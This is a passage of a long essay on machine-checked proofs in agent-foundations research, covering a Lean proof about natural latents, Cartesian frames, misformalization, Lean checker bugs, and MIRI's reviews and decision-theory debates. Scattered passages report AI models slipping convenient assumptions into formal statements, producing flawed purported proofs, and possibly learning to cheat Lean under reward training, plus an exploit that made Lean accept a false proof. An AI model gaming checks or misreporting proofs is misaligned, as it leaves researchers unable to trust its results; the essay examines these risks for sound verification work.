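In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture itself, with the original error measures. Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways of using AI models to formalize and prove statements in Lean. The theorem applies to any two variables with finitely many values. It states that there is a constant C such that, for every such pair, some function Γ of the two variables satisfies

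I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of Λ. The proof gives C = 1,771.

The conjecture had therefore survived the failure of the resampling theorem, but the factor of 1,771 is far above the two or three requested in the bounty. In the camera example, the theorem guarantees a function with a total error of at most 1,771 × 0.333, or about 590 bits, while copying one report gives a total error of 0.453 bits. The guarantee would improve on copying only if some stochastic latent had a total error below 0.453 ÷ 1,771, or about 0.00026 bits.

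Readers soon used AI models to lower the constant C. One reader lowered it to 698 with Anthropic's Claude Fable, and a later contribution lowered it to 96, which raises the threshold in the camera example to about 0.005 bits.

The lower bound on the constant also improved. Lorell's numerical work had repeatedly produced a value of about 1.838, which suggested that this might be the true constant. Harwood and Gillen had independently found roughly the same number. A reader doubted it and then posted a lower bound of 1.948. Both searches had given too low a figure, probably because neither had reached the worst cases. The best possible constant is at least 1.948 and at most 96, and Lorell expects it to be between two and five.

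### Did Lean check the right statement?

Someone still had to check that the formal statement matched the conjecture Wentworth and Lorell had in mind. The first reader to report a check had asked a team of AI models to compare the two and look for exploits, and the models found nothing wrong. The reader joked that this settled the matter unless the models were conspiring. Someone replied that a model reading another model's work might fall into the same way of thinking without conspiring.

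A second check, which didn't depend on any model's judgement, used a formal version of the conjecture that another researcher had written by hand before Lorell's post appeared. Lorell's files, with a little code to connect the two sets of definitions, were enough to prove this version in Lean too. The researcher had seen AI systems slip in convenient assumptions, but a system that had done so here would have had trouble proving a statement it hadn't written. The researcher also ran the proof through a checker designed to withstand deliberate attempts to fool Lean. Two people could still have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but it is short, and other readers who examined the definitions thought they were right.

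Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, checked the follow-up work. It rebuilt the proof of 698 from scratch and confirmed that it had no gaps and used only Lean's standard axioms. It also noticed that the file proved 698 only for an intermediate quantity, while the main theorems still used the old figure of 1,771, so the headline described a theorem that nobody had yet stated in the code.

Another reader extended the theorem to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The reader had looked over the formal definitions and approved them, but then realised that they expressed a weaker condition than intended. The proof covered latents recoverable from the remaining variables when any one is left out, but the reader had meant latents recoverable from any single variable. Lean could not have caught this mistake, since both statements were true. The reader later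 posted proofs for both conditions and every condition in between.

### A stronger version that failed

Lorell's theorem adds the three errors together, so Γ may have a larger mediation error than Λ if Γ's redundancy errors are small enough. One reader wanted a stricter result in which Γ's mediation error can't exceed Λ's and only the redundancy errors can increase, within a limit set by a constant. The reader added that if this version was false, it would be useful to know how.

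Someone else posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5, which the cameras can also illustrate. The latent shows the first report at random 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.99 × 0.547 = 0.542, and its total redundancy error is 0.01 × 0.453 = 0.0045. A function that is always blank has a mediation error of 0.547, which is just over the limit. Every other function of the reports has a total redundancy error of at least 0.453, 100 times the latent's. If the latent shows the report one time in a million, the ratio is a million, so no constant is large enough.

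The example works because a stochastic latent can choose between two rules by coin toss, while a function must follow one. It doesn't refute Lorell's version, because the blank's total error of 0.547 is barely above the latent's 0.546. The reader who had proposed the stricter version agreed that it was false and began looking for a weaker one. By the standard set out at the start, a single exchange resolved that question, because both people were discussing the same inequality and either could check the arithmetic.

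### A proof that nobody has explained

Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company", and had not gone through its details carefully. A reader asked why the problem had been so hard, suggesting that some missing theory might make the proof short, or that the conjecture might be unnatural and provable only by an unnatural argument. Lorell had no idea, but thought the answer might already be in the Lean files.

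The failed proof offered a reason why deterministic latents should exist: one could resample a latent, adjust it and merge its values. It was also clear enough for two outsiders to find the mistake. The new proof gives no such explanation, and Lorell would still like a constructive version that shows how to build Γ. In principle, one can find Γ by trying every function of the two variables. In the camera example, only 15 functions differ in more than their labels, but for two variables with ten values each there are more than 10¹¹⁵.

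This is why Lorell cares about the constant. If the true value is about two, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true, while a proof that comes close to two would have to follow the structure of the problem. One reader who had worked on the problem for some time thought many other questions mattered more to the study of natural abstractions.

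Another reader had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the same theorem. The model produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant, then found and fixed flaws in it dozens of times, until the reader could no longer tell how much of it was real and gave up. Lorell's version impressed this reader because Lean had checked it. The reader promised to spend as long as necessary understanding a proof with a small constant, once someone found one.

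## Cartesian frames in a proof assistant, and what machine checking leaves to readers

Readers could check that Lorell's Lean file on natural latents stated the right conjecture because the conjecture is a single inequality. Checking is harder when a theory gives mathematical definitions to everyday words. Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) opened a sequence of twelve forum posts that define what it means for an agent to "control" or "observe" something. A proof can show that a theorem follows from these exact definitions, but saying that an agent that meets the definition of "observe" is really observing something is a modelling claim.

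### Rain and umbrellas

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option for the agent, each column is an option for the environment, and each cell is the possible world that results. Mathematicians already studied such tables as "Chu spaces", and Garrabrant renamed them to show that he was interpreting them in terms of agents. The table has no built-in inputs, outputs or passage of time. Garrabrant wanted to recover these from the pattern of the cells.

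In the standard example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and the environment decides the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

An agent can ensure a property of the world if every cell in some row has that property, and can prevent it if some row has no cell with that property. The agent controls the property if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It doesn't control the rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

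In a Cartesian frame, an agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first in rainy worlds and the same result as the second in all others. If the two options are "umbrella" and "no umbrella", the agent needs a row for "umbrella in rain, no umbrella in sun". The table has no such row, so this agent can't observe whether it is raining.

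Now let the agent look out of the window before it leaves. It gains two options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if it rains | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

In this theory, to observe something is to be able to make one's choice depend on it. Combining any two rows gives a row already in the table, so this agent can observe the rain, even though the table does not include the window.

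This has some odd consequences. A bystander with only one option can observe everything, because any instruction of the form "if it rains do this, otherwise do that" tells it to do the one thing it can do. An agent that chooses both the weather and whether to carry an umbrella, and so fully controls which world results, can observe nothing that it controls. More generally, no agent can both control and observe the same property, as long as the environment has at least one option. To do both for carrying an umbrella, an agent would need an option that follows the instruction "if you end up with an umbrella, go without one, and otherwise take one".

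Garrabrant acknowledges that one might prefer to call the bystander blind. He answers that the theory is about choices, and that its nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. That is a reason for the definition, but a reader who thinks observing requires learning something can accept every theorem in the sequence and still object to calling this "observing".

### A correction that took one line

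The tenth post defines an operation called externalizing, which moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. To externalize a question such as "is it raining?", one sorts the agent's options into groups, putting two options together if they lead to the same answer in every column. The environment then chooses the group, and the agent chooses an option within each group.

A reader claimed that once a question has been externalized, the agent can always observe the answer. The reader sketched a proof but admitted skipping some steps. The reply was that the two-by-two umbrella table is a counterexample, since externalizing the weather doesn't change the table and the agent still can't observe the rain.

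The reader didn't see this and worked through the example. On the reader's calculation, "umbrella" and "no umbrella" went into separate groups. The environment then chooses between the groups, and the agent has only one option left:

| | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only option | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

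The umbrella makes no difference to whether it rains. Both options give "yes" in the first column and "no" in the second, so they belong in the same group, and the environment gains nothing to choose. The claim had seemed to hold because an agent with one option observes everything. The reply to the reader gave only the corrected group. The reader agreed at once and saw that the same misreading had spoiled the proof.

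The reply also gave a true version of the claim, which internalizes the question before externalizing it. Internalizing lets the agent choose the weather as well, so the agent has four options and the environment has no real choice. Externalizing then returns the weather to the environment. The four options split into a rainy group and a sunny group, and the agent must pick one option from each, with or without an umbrella. The four ways to do this are the four rows of the table with the window.

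This dispute was resolved quickly because the reader wrote out each set, which showed exactly where the two readings of the definition differed. A general argument about externalizing could have gone on much longer.

### Checking the rest of the sequence

Other mistakes were purely mathematical. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), Garrabrant originally stated that if an agent may choose which of two games to play, it controls exactly what it could control in one game or the other. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, posted a counterexample with two possible worlds, x and y.

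| | Game 1, column 1 | Game 1, column 2 | Game 2, column 1 | Game 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | y | x | x | y |
| Row 2 | x | x | y | y |

In game 1 the agent can ensure x with the second row but can't prevent it, because both rows contain an x. In game 2 it can prevent x but can't ensure it. So it doesn't control x in either game. An agent that can also choose the game does control x, because it can ensure x by playing the second row of game 1 and prevent x by playing the second row of game 2.

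Garrabrant deleted the claim and remarked, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." Early versions of the theory had dealt only with what an agent can ensure, where the corresponding rule is usually true. Control became part of the theory much later.

The eleventh post offers eight definitions of observing and argues that they are equivalent. Under one of them, the agent with the window amounts to two agents, one choosing for rainy worlds and the other for sunny worlds, and the environment determines which one acts. With two options each, they give the same four rows as before. The agreement between such different definitions is some evidence that the concept isn't an accident of wording, as with the many equivalent versions of FairBot.

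Readers who went through the proofs found several gaps, mostly in cases an author is likely to overlook. One definition failed when there were no possible worlds, so Garrabrant added the assumption that there is at least one. Another failed for an agent with no options and needed an exception. One argument started from a different definition than the stated one, which left an implication unproved. A step in the longest proof wrongly treated a quantity as independent of the agent's choice. The reader who found this error fixed it with Rohin Shah's help by first removing duplicate rows and columns.

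Kumar formalized the sequence in HOL in 2021. A proof assistant requires an argument even where an author has written "trivial", and it requires proofs to cover the empty set. The corrections on the forum were of this sort, but the exchanges don't mention HOL, so it would be wrong to credit the software with them. No one in these exchanges used a proof assistant to decide what a definition meant. The reader with the umbrella needed someone to point out the right group. HOL would have rejected that reader's faulty proof, but it would have accepted a proof that the one-option bystander "observes" everything, because that is true on Garrabrant's definition.

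Garrabrant has also doubted that the definition is the best match for the word "observe". In the comments on the eleventh post, Garrabrant described a weaker condition, that an agent can observe something once it has been externalized, and said this might agree better with philosophical intuition. Formalizing both conditions would show how they are related, but not which of them people mean by "observe".

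### True but empty

A misformalization can be hard to notice because nothing in the file is false. Suppose someone wants to show that a well-informed, powerful agent stays dry, and states the theorem as "If an agent controls and observes whether it has an umbrella, it stays dry." Lean accepts a short proof of this theorem.

```lean
theorem stays_dry (Controls Observes StaysDry : Prop)
    (never_both : ¬(Controls ∧ Observes)) :
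    Controls ∧ Observes → StaysDry :=
  fun h => absurd h never_both
```

The second line assumes Garrabrant's result that no agent both controls and observes the same thing. The third line states the theorem, and the last line proves it by showing that its "if" part contradicts that result. The theorem is true because no agent meets its condition. The same proof would work with "gets soaked" or "never harms anyone" in place of "stays dry".

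The trick is easy to see here because it takes only four lines. In a long file, the impossible condition might be spread over a dozen definitions, each reasonable on its own. Someone who reads only the final theorem and sees that Lean found no errors would conclude that an agent with certain impressive properties never harms anyone.

Ilin and Nugent guarded against this in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026). (A "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.) They had Anthropic's Claude Code formalize a theorem of Alexander Grothendieck's, a standard result in graduate-level geometry, from a textbook proof. They wrote the statement themselves and used only definitions already in mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so that the AI system couldn't invent a definition that made the theorem trivial. Claude Code produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine working days.

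Nugent and Ilin then reviewed the code the system had written along the way. One of them, an expert on mathlib, spent a week on the review and judged 61 of the 62 new definitions to be poor. Many were far too specific. One just gave a new name to the statement that a number is less than the dimension of a space, which made the code harder to read and stopped some of Lean's automatic tools from working. The system spent about two weeks responding to the review. It fixed the file names and generalized the theorems the reviewer had listed, but its definitions didn't noticeably improve.

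This evidence comes from one theorem, and the reviewer, who was also an author, complained that other people couldn't reuse the definitions, not that they had the wrong meaning. The result still matters for semi-formal frameworks. Mathematicians agreed on the definitions for Grothendieck's theorem decades ago, but to formalize functional decision theory, someone would have to supply a definition of subjunctive dependence. Ilin and Nugent found that the AI system was worst at choosing definitions.

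*FormaTheoria* (2026) provides more direct evidence about meaning. It reports on an automated attempt to formalize parts of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, which produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean. Lean checked that the proofs were valid, while a separate review compared the translated statements with the original mathematics. In one part of the project, 11 of 14 sections failed this review the first time. These were well-understood theorems with precise published statements, so a theory whose readers disagree about its meaning would probably be harder to translate correctly.

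Some tools try to make the comparison easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that lists each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the passage in the paper that it formalizes. It marks any assumption the paper left unstated, and the author can confirm the list without reading any Lean proofs. The system's creators ran it on their own work. It proved all twelve results of a paper on optimal transport as printed. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two others, neither of them a main result, that could not be repaired without changing the original claim. The method needs an author who knows what each assumption was supposed to mean. Dai could have explained the assumptions of updateless decision theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't confirm a list for logical counterfactuals because they haven't decided what those mean.

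### Bugs in the checker

All of this assumes that the software accepts only valid proofs. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a way to make Lean accept a false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit on a screen. Anthropic had announced a genuine formalization of the theorem, which took 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to a function that extracts part of a string. Lean can evaluate such a function by following its logical definition or by compiling and running it. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program returned the entire original text. This made it possible to prove that an empty string was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

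Trail of Bits stressed that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, was not at fault. A proof that uses the compiled program relies on the compiler as well as the kernel, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the false proof's axioms in Lean would have seen it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the more urgent half of the problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the other half within five days.

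A different bug did affect the kernel. Kumar found that the kernel mishandled certain inductive types, which are data types built from smaller pieces of the same kind. He used the bug to make Lean accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. This was a publicity stunt for a company that uses a rival checker, and anyone who read the proof could see the cheat. Writing the faulty data type as ordinary Lean source code also produced an error before the type reached the kernel.

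One remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues did this for the kernel of HOL Light in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They defined what statements in its logic mean, proved by machine that its rules lead only to true statements, and produced a working version of the kernel that provably follows those rules. They also covered the rules for introducing new definitions, which an earlier verification had left out. Volunteers are working on a similar proof for Lean.

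Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will mislead experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. One expects it will, arguing that AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts and that such training reliably teaches models to cheat. The other agrees that models will cheat but thinks Lean gives people so many ways to inspect a proof that they will catch the cheating sooner. A proof that exploits a bug would count, and so would one with a subtly wrong statement, a possibility the second specialist admits to having thought less about.

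For the frameworks discussed so far, wrong statements are a greater danger than bugs in Lean. Many people have a reason to look for a bug in Lean, because it affects everyone who uses the software, but usually only a handful care whether a particular Lean definition of "observe" or "natural latent" matches what its author meant.

### Do proof assistants help agent foundations?

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification, doubted on LessWrong that proof assistants would help agent foundations researchers make progress or teach the subject. Dougherty thought these researchers cared less about certainty than about the understanding that lets a mathematician tell a harmless typo from a fatal one. They also work mostly with assumptions that nobody has stated yet. Formalization begins once someone writes an assumption down as a premise, and the software does not check whether that premise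 is true.

Dougherty also considered a friend's suggestion to divide a million-line proof equally among a thousand experts. Dougherty guessed that this might make people two or three times as confident as trusting the software alone would. Still, no single expert would understand the whole proof, and a proof about the safety of an AI system might be so inelegant that people would need a machine to write even its statement.

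A commenter answered that unstated assumptions were the reason to formalize, and imagined a table with a row for each proposed approach to alignment and a column for each assumption the approaches need. One assumption might be that a certain kind of training never produces strategic behaviour. This is probably false, but once it is in the table, researchers can try to replace it with a weaker, better supported assumption. Another participant warned that having AI translate arguments into formal code is almost useless unless somebody reads the code.

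The history of Cartesian frames supports both sides. Careful checking revealed assumptions that the author hadn't noticed, such as the existence of at least one possible world. The proofs needed these assumptions, but adding them changed nobody's view of what an agent is. The harder assumption, that being able to condition a choice on the rain amounts to observing it, was visible from the first post, and no proof depended on whether it was right. Dougherty's doubts therefore seem well founded for frameworks whose main terms are still undefined, but too pessimistic for those that have reached an exact conjecture, such as natural latents or bounded FairBots.

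### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians have also had a long dispute about what a theory means. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, these primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is less than 9. The conjecture is that c is seldom much larger than this product. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, only finitely many such sums have a c that exceeds the product raised to that exponent.

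In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that derived the abc conjecture from a theory he had developed largely alone. Few people could follow it. After several days of discussion with him in 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that the proof of one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating separate copies of an object as the same, when the argument depended on keeping them distinct. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021, but this didn't persuade the critics. In 2025 Mochizuki argued for translating the theory into Lean.

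The two sides face much the same problem as the reader with the umbrella, who put two options in separate groups when they belonged in one under the definition. A table with four cells was enough to show that mistake, but Mochizuki and his critics have no similarly small example that both accept as a fair test of the theory.

A successful Lean proof could still settle whether the abc conjecture is true, even for people who never understand Mochizuki's theory. The conjecture takes a few lines to state, using only whole numbers and primes, and both sides agree on what it means. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the translators had misread him at Corollary 3.12, as he says of Scholze and Stix. With Cartesian frames, even a successful proof is open to this kind of objection, because the disputed word, "observe", is in the theorem itself.

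## Outside review, structured debate and rewriting by others

Other people can tell an author that readers have misunderstood a definition, which a proof assistant can't detect. Agent foundations researchers and their funders have tried commissioning reviews, holding public debates, and restating someone's argument until that person accepts the restatement.

### A funder commissions reviews

Much of the theory described so far came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have included Yudkowsky, Soares, Garrabrant and Demski. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, was considering a grant to MIRI but found its research "especially difficult to evaluate". MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered particularly noteworthy.

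Four of these results existed as papers or drafts. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each one, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, on logical induction, so it presented it in person to Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

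Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to obtain, and whether they improved understanding of how to reason before working out everything one's beliefs imply. It asked the advisers to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and, separately, whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts Soares had made before the outside reviews began.

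| Paper | Forecast: bad | Forecast: middling | Forecast: good | How outside reviewers received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | favourably |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | with very mixed views |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | without enthusiasm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | without enthusiasm, and one found gaps in the proof |

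Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe, and thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

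### Disagreements about the point of a result

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how far apart the reviewers and authors were. *Asymptotic Convergence* studies a predictor that must keep guessing the results of computations while the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer thought that the delays would hardly matter if the computations were all of one kind, since enough answers would eventually arrive, and that the predictor would need to be told which kind it was facing if there were several. Soares replied that the predictor was supposed to face all computations in a single stream and learn to predict the predictable ones, but he wasn't sure he had understood the objection.

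The same reviewer asked why the authors hadn't used the simplest standard method, which weights each source of predictions by its record. Soares pointed to an example in the paper that was designed to make that method fail. The two outside reviewers disagreed about how new the work was and how hard it would be to reproduce. The first thought an existing framework for delayed feedback would have been "completely sufficient", while the second thought the set-up was too novel to build on earlier work. The first estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and another month or two to write a correct proof, while the second estimated a day or two for a competent graduate student.

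The gaps in the proof were easier to discuss, because that didn't require agreement on what the paper was for. One step took an upper bound on the probability that a random total exceeds a fixed number M and applied it to an M that was itself random. This can fail completely, because if M is the total itself, the total always reaches it. The reviewer suggested a remedy and suspected that the whole proof could be fixed. Soares, who had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications of two other steps the reviewer had questioned.

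*Inductive Coherence* gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical formulas and revising them as it runs. An outside reviewer objected that its running time grows doubly exponentially, and that someone who has to decide early cannot tell how close the current probability is to the final one. Soares answered that he was trying to extend ideal theories of reasoning that no computer can run, so he took a doubly exponential running time mainly as a sign that the procedure was computable. The objection is right if the goal is to help reasoners with limited time, as the reviewer wanted.

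Soares had counted these two papers as a single result. One is about respecting logical relations between statements and the other is about learning from observed patterns. Surprisingly, the obvious methods for doing each were incompatible. The reviewers assessed the papers separately, though one adviser noticed the conflict between the methods and thought it might be more interesting than the paper under review.

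MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made progress. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence of a lack of progress. A forum commenter found this defence unconvincing after such a thorough review process, and thought it made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The favourable review of the HOL paper also counts against the defence. The paper builds a way for HOL to reason about proofs in HOL. Its outside reviewer found it exceptionally well written and an important milestone, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The paper belonged to an established field with agreed terms, so the reviewer could judge it without first learning why MIRI cared about the work.

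The advisers doubted the same paper's relevance because they expected practical AI systems to rely on heuristics, not proofs. Soares expected this too, but thought that heuristics approximating an unsound ideal would probably also fail. He traced most of the disagreement to two questions that reviewing a theorem could not settle: how hard it is to align a very capable AI system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can change which kind of system people build first.

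### Logical induction

MIRI published logical induction in September 2016. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the statement's current probability. Suppose that, for many distant digits of π, a share in "this digit is 7" sells for 50 cents. A trader who sells one share for each digit pays out about one time in ten and gains an average of 40 cents a share, so the price has to fall towards 10 cents. Or suppose that, for a single digit, shares in "this digit is 7" and "this digit is 3" each cost 60 cents. A trader can sell both for $1.20 and will owe at most $1. Prices that give traders no lasting way to profit must therefore fit both patterns and logic, two aims that were pursued separately in the earlier papers.

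The exact condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues defined every term in this condition and proved that an algorithm can meet it, which settled whether a computable method could have both properties. But the guarantees concern the long run, so one adviser's objection to *Inductive Coherence* still applies, that a system can be badly wrong when it has to act.

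In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It cited a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, and said it had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research because of most of its advisers' arguments. The review changed its estimate of the chance that MIRI's work would prove extremely valuable, but did not resolve the argument about relevance.

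Logical induction also did not supply the logical counterfactuals that functional decision theory needs. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has almost worked out that it will take one box, and the price of "it takes both" is 0.001. If the price of "it takes both and finds the million" is 0.0009, the probability of finding the million, given that the agent takes both, is 90%. If that price is 0.00001, the probability is 1%. A trader who thinks 90% is absurd can bet against it, but the bet pays only if the agent takes both boxes, which it never does, so the market has no reliable way to correct the figure.

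An agent could settle such bets by sometimes acting at random, but a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. In Troll Bridge, for example, the explosion depends on why the agent crosses. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a later proposal that also uses logical induction, and acknowledges that basic questions about its performance remain unsettled. In 2016, one adviser doubted that progress on logical uncertainty would help with counterfactuals. Soares replied that an agent needs probabilities for statements about its own output, including the impossible ones, before it can reason about them. Those probabilities may be necessary, as he argued, but they haven't been enough to solve the problem of counterfactuals.

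### Restating an argument for its author to correct

Soares later blamed himself for some of the 2016 misunderstandings. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote up his understanding of MIRI's agenda, and Soares discovered that he had failed to convey many ideas he thought he had explained. He concluded that he should have spent much more time asking Dewey to explain them back.

People from the two organisations used this method in a 2021 conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, said he had been treating functional decision theory as an updateless version of causal decision theory. Garrabrant replied that theories differ on three separate questions. Carlsmith restated the questions in his own words and asked whether he was getting closer. Demski corrected one restatement, in which the agent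 compared possible algorithms for itself, because an agent can't change its whole algorithm. Demski split that question into three options, which gave the following classification.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does the agent treat itself as controlling? | one act by one copy, the same act by every copy, or a whole policy |
| How does it suppose that it has chosen an option? | by conditioning, or by intervening |
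| What information does it use to compare options? | everything it has observed, or an earlier set of beliefs |

This allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of theory. Nick Beckstead, also of Open Philanthropy, said he had previously thought only in terms of the last two questions. Carlsmith then asked for a case in which choosing a policy differs from ignoring what one has observed, and Demski named counterfactual mugging. In that case, an agent that has seen heads refuses to pay if it compares policies using everything it has observed, but pays if it compares them using its earlier beliefs.

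In the same conversation, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said the 2017 paper was meant to be neutral between conditioning and intervening, but conceded that it had failed to make this clear. Carlsmith had understood the printed text correctly. Demski and Bensinger disagreed about what the name "functional decision theory" covers. Demski said that a functional decision theory may or may not be updateless, and counted Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory as one that isn't. Bensinger thought the name was never meant to include the older theory.

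Beckstead asked how, in principle, a voter could estimate how many other people's votes go along with their own, since the theory says that people control the choices of agents who "sufficiently resemble" them. Demski's own answer was to ask how strongly the decisions are correlated, and how that changes if one forgets "some" relevant information, but it gave no rule for what to forget. Restating a view the author already holds can correct a reader's account of it, but here the author had no definition to check the reader's version against.

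A restatement that replaces the original can also create new disputes. For example, Kosoy and Matolcsi objected to the title of Xu's version of Christiano's argument. Jenner, Lang and Chan reduced this risk in their review of natural abstractions by consulting Wentworth. These cases support checking with the original author, but they are too few to show how often it works.

### Debating in public

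In 2023 the blogger omnizoid (now Bentham's Bulldog) offered to debate anyone about functional decision theory. In the replies to *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, one reader declined because what seemed obvious to each side baffled the other, and recommended starting with Newcomb's problem. Another asked for a version of the theory that a computer could run. Someone had already made one using provability logic, but called it "a bit tautological", because anyone who agrees to translate decision problems into its formulas has already accepted most of the theory.

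One respondent said there was no known problem in which functional decision theory chooses wrongly. Another replied with a list of open problems that Slepnev had compiled years before, including two in which the theory seems to choose wrongly. In one of the two, a predictor with less computing power than the agent reasons about the agent without simulating it. A defender of the theory first said it would take one box in this case, but then noticed that the predictor runs no copy of the agent and promised to think about it more.

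A researcher who studies learning agents suggested considering repeated versions of the problems instead. If Newcomb's problem repeats, an agent can compare its average winnings from each choice, so almost any reasonable learning algorithm ends up taking one box, even one that its designer thinks of as causal. The same algorithms fail in counterfactual mugging. Another participant objected that people had wanted these decision theories precisely for problems that happen once. The researcher agreed that important one-time cases remained unsolved but considered repeated ones a natural place to start.

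The offer led to a written debate, which Heighn opened in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. By the third post they had found what Heighn called a possible crux. The blogger thought the theory might describe the type of agent one should want to be, but was a terrible account of what to do in a particular situation. Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that these are the same question. The blogger's next post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, reduced the dispute to four disagreements and defended the blogger's earlier position on each.

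Heighn then strengthened one of the blogger's examples before answering it. In the example, an almost perfect predictor creates only people it predicts will cut off their legs once they exist, and everyone would rather live without legs than not exist. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, Heighn accepted that followers of the theory would cut off their legs, because the same decision procedure also operates in the predictor's head before they exist. The blogger considered this ridiculous for someone who already exists. They agreed on what the theory recommends, but neither had given the other a reason to judge it by a different standard. MacAskill and Demski had reached the same disagreement over Bomb. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* still described an impasse.

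An audience may make concessions harder. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* suggests that debaters may avoid admitting mistakes because they worry about how they look, and describes trials of formats that protect their status. In April 2026 the presenter Liv Boeree tried another format with two writers on AI policy. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* calls the format experimental and explains that each writer had to make the best case for the other's view, attack their own, and look for a solution that combined both views. Heighn voluntarily did part of this with the strengthened example, which clarified the disagreement but did not end it.

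### Working with an opponent

Chris Leong, who was working with Demski on an "adversarial collaboration" about whether evidential decision theory is a promising approach, replied to the 2023 offer. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this method as a way for scientists with conflicting models to design studies together that test their competing predictions. It is more demanding than a debate because opponents have to agree in advance on what would count as evidence against each of their views.

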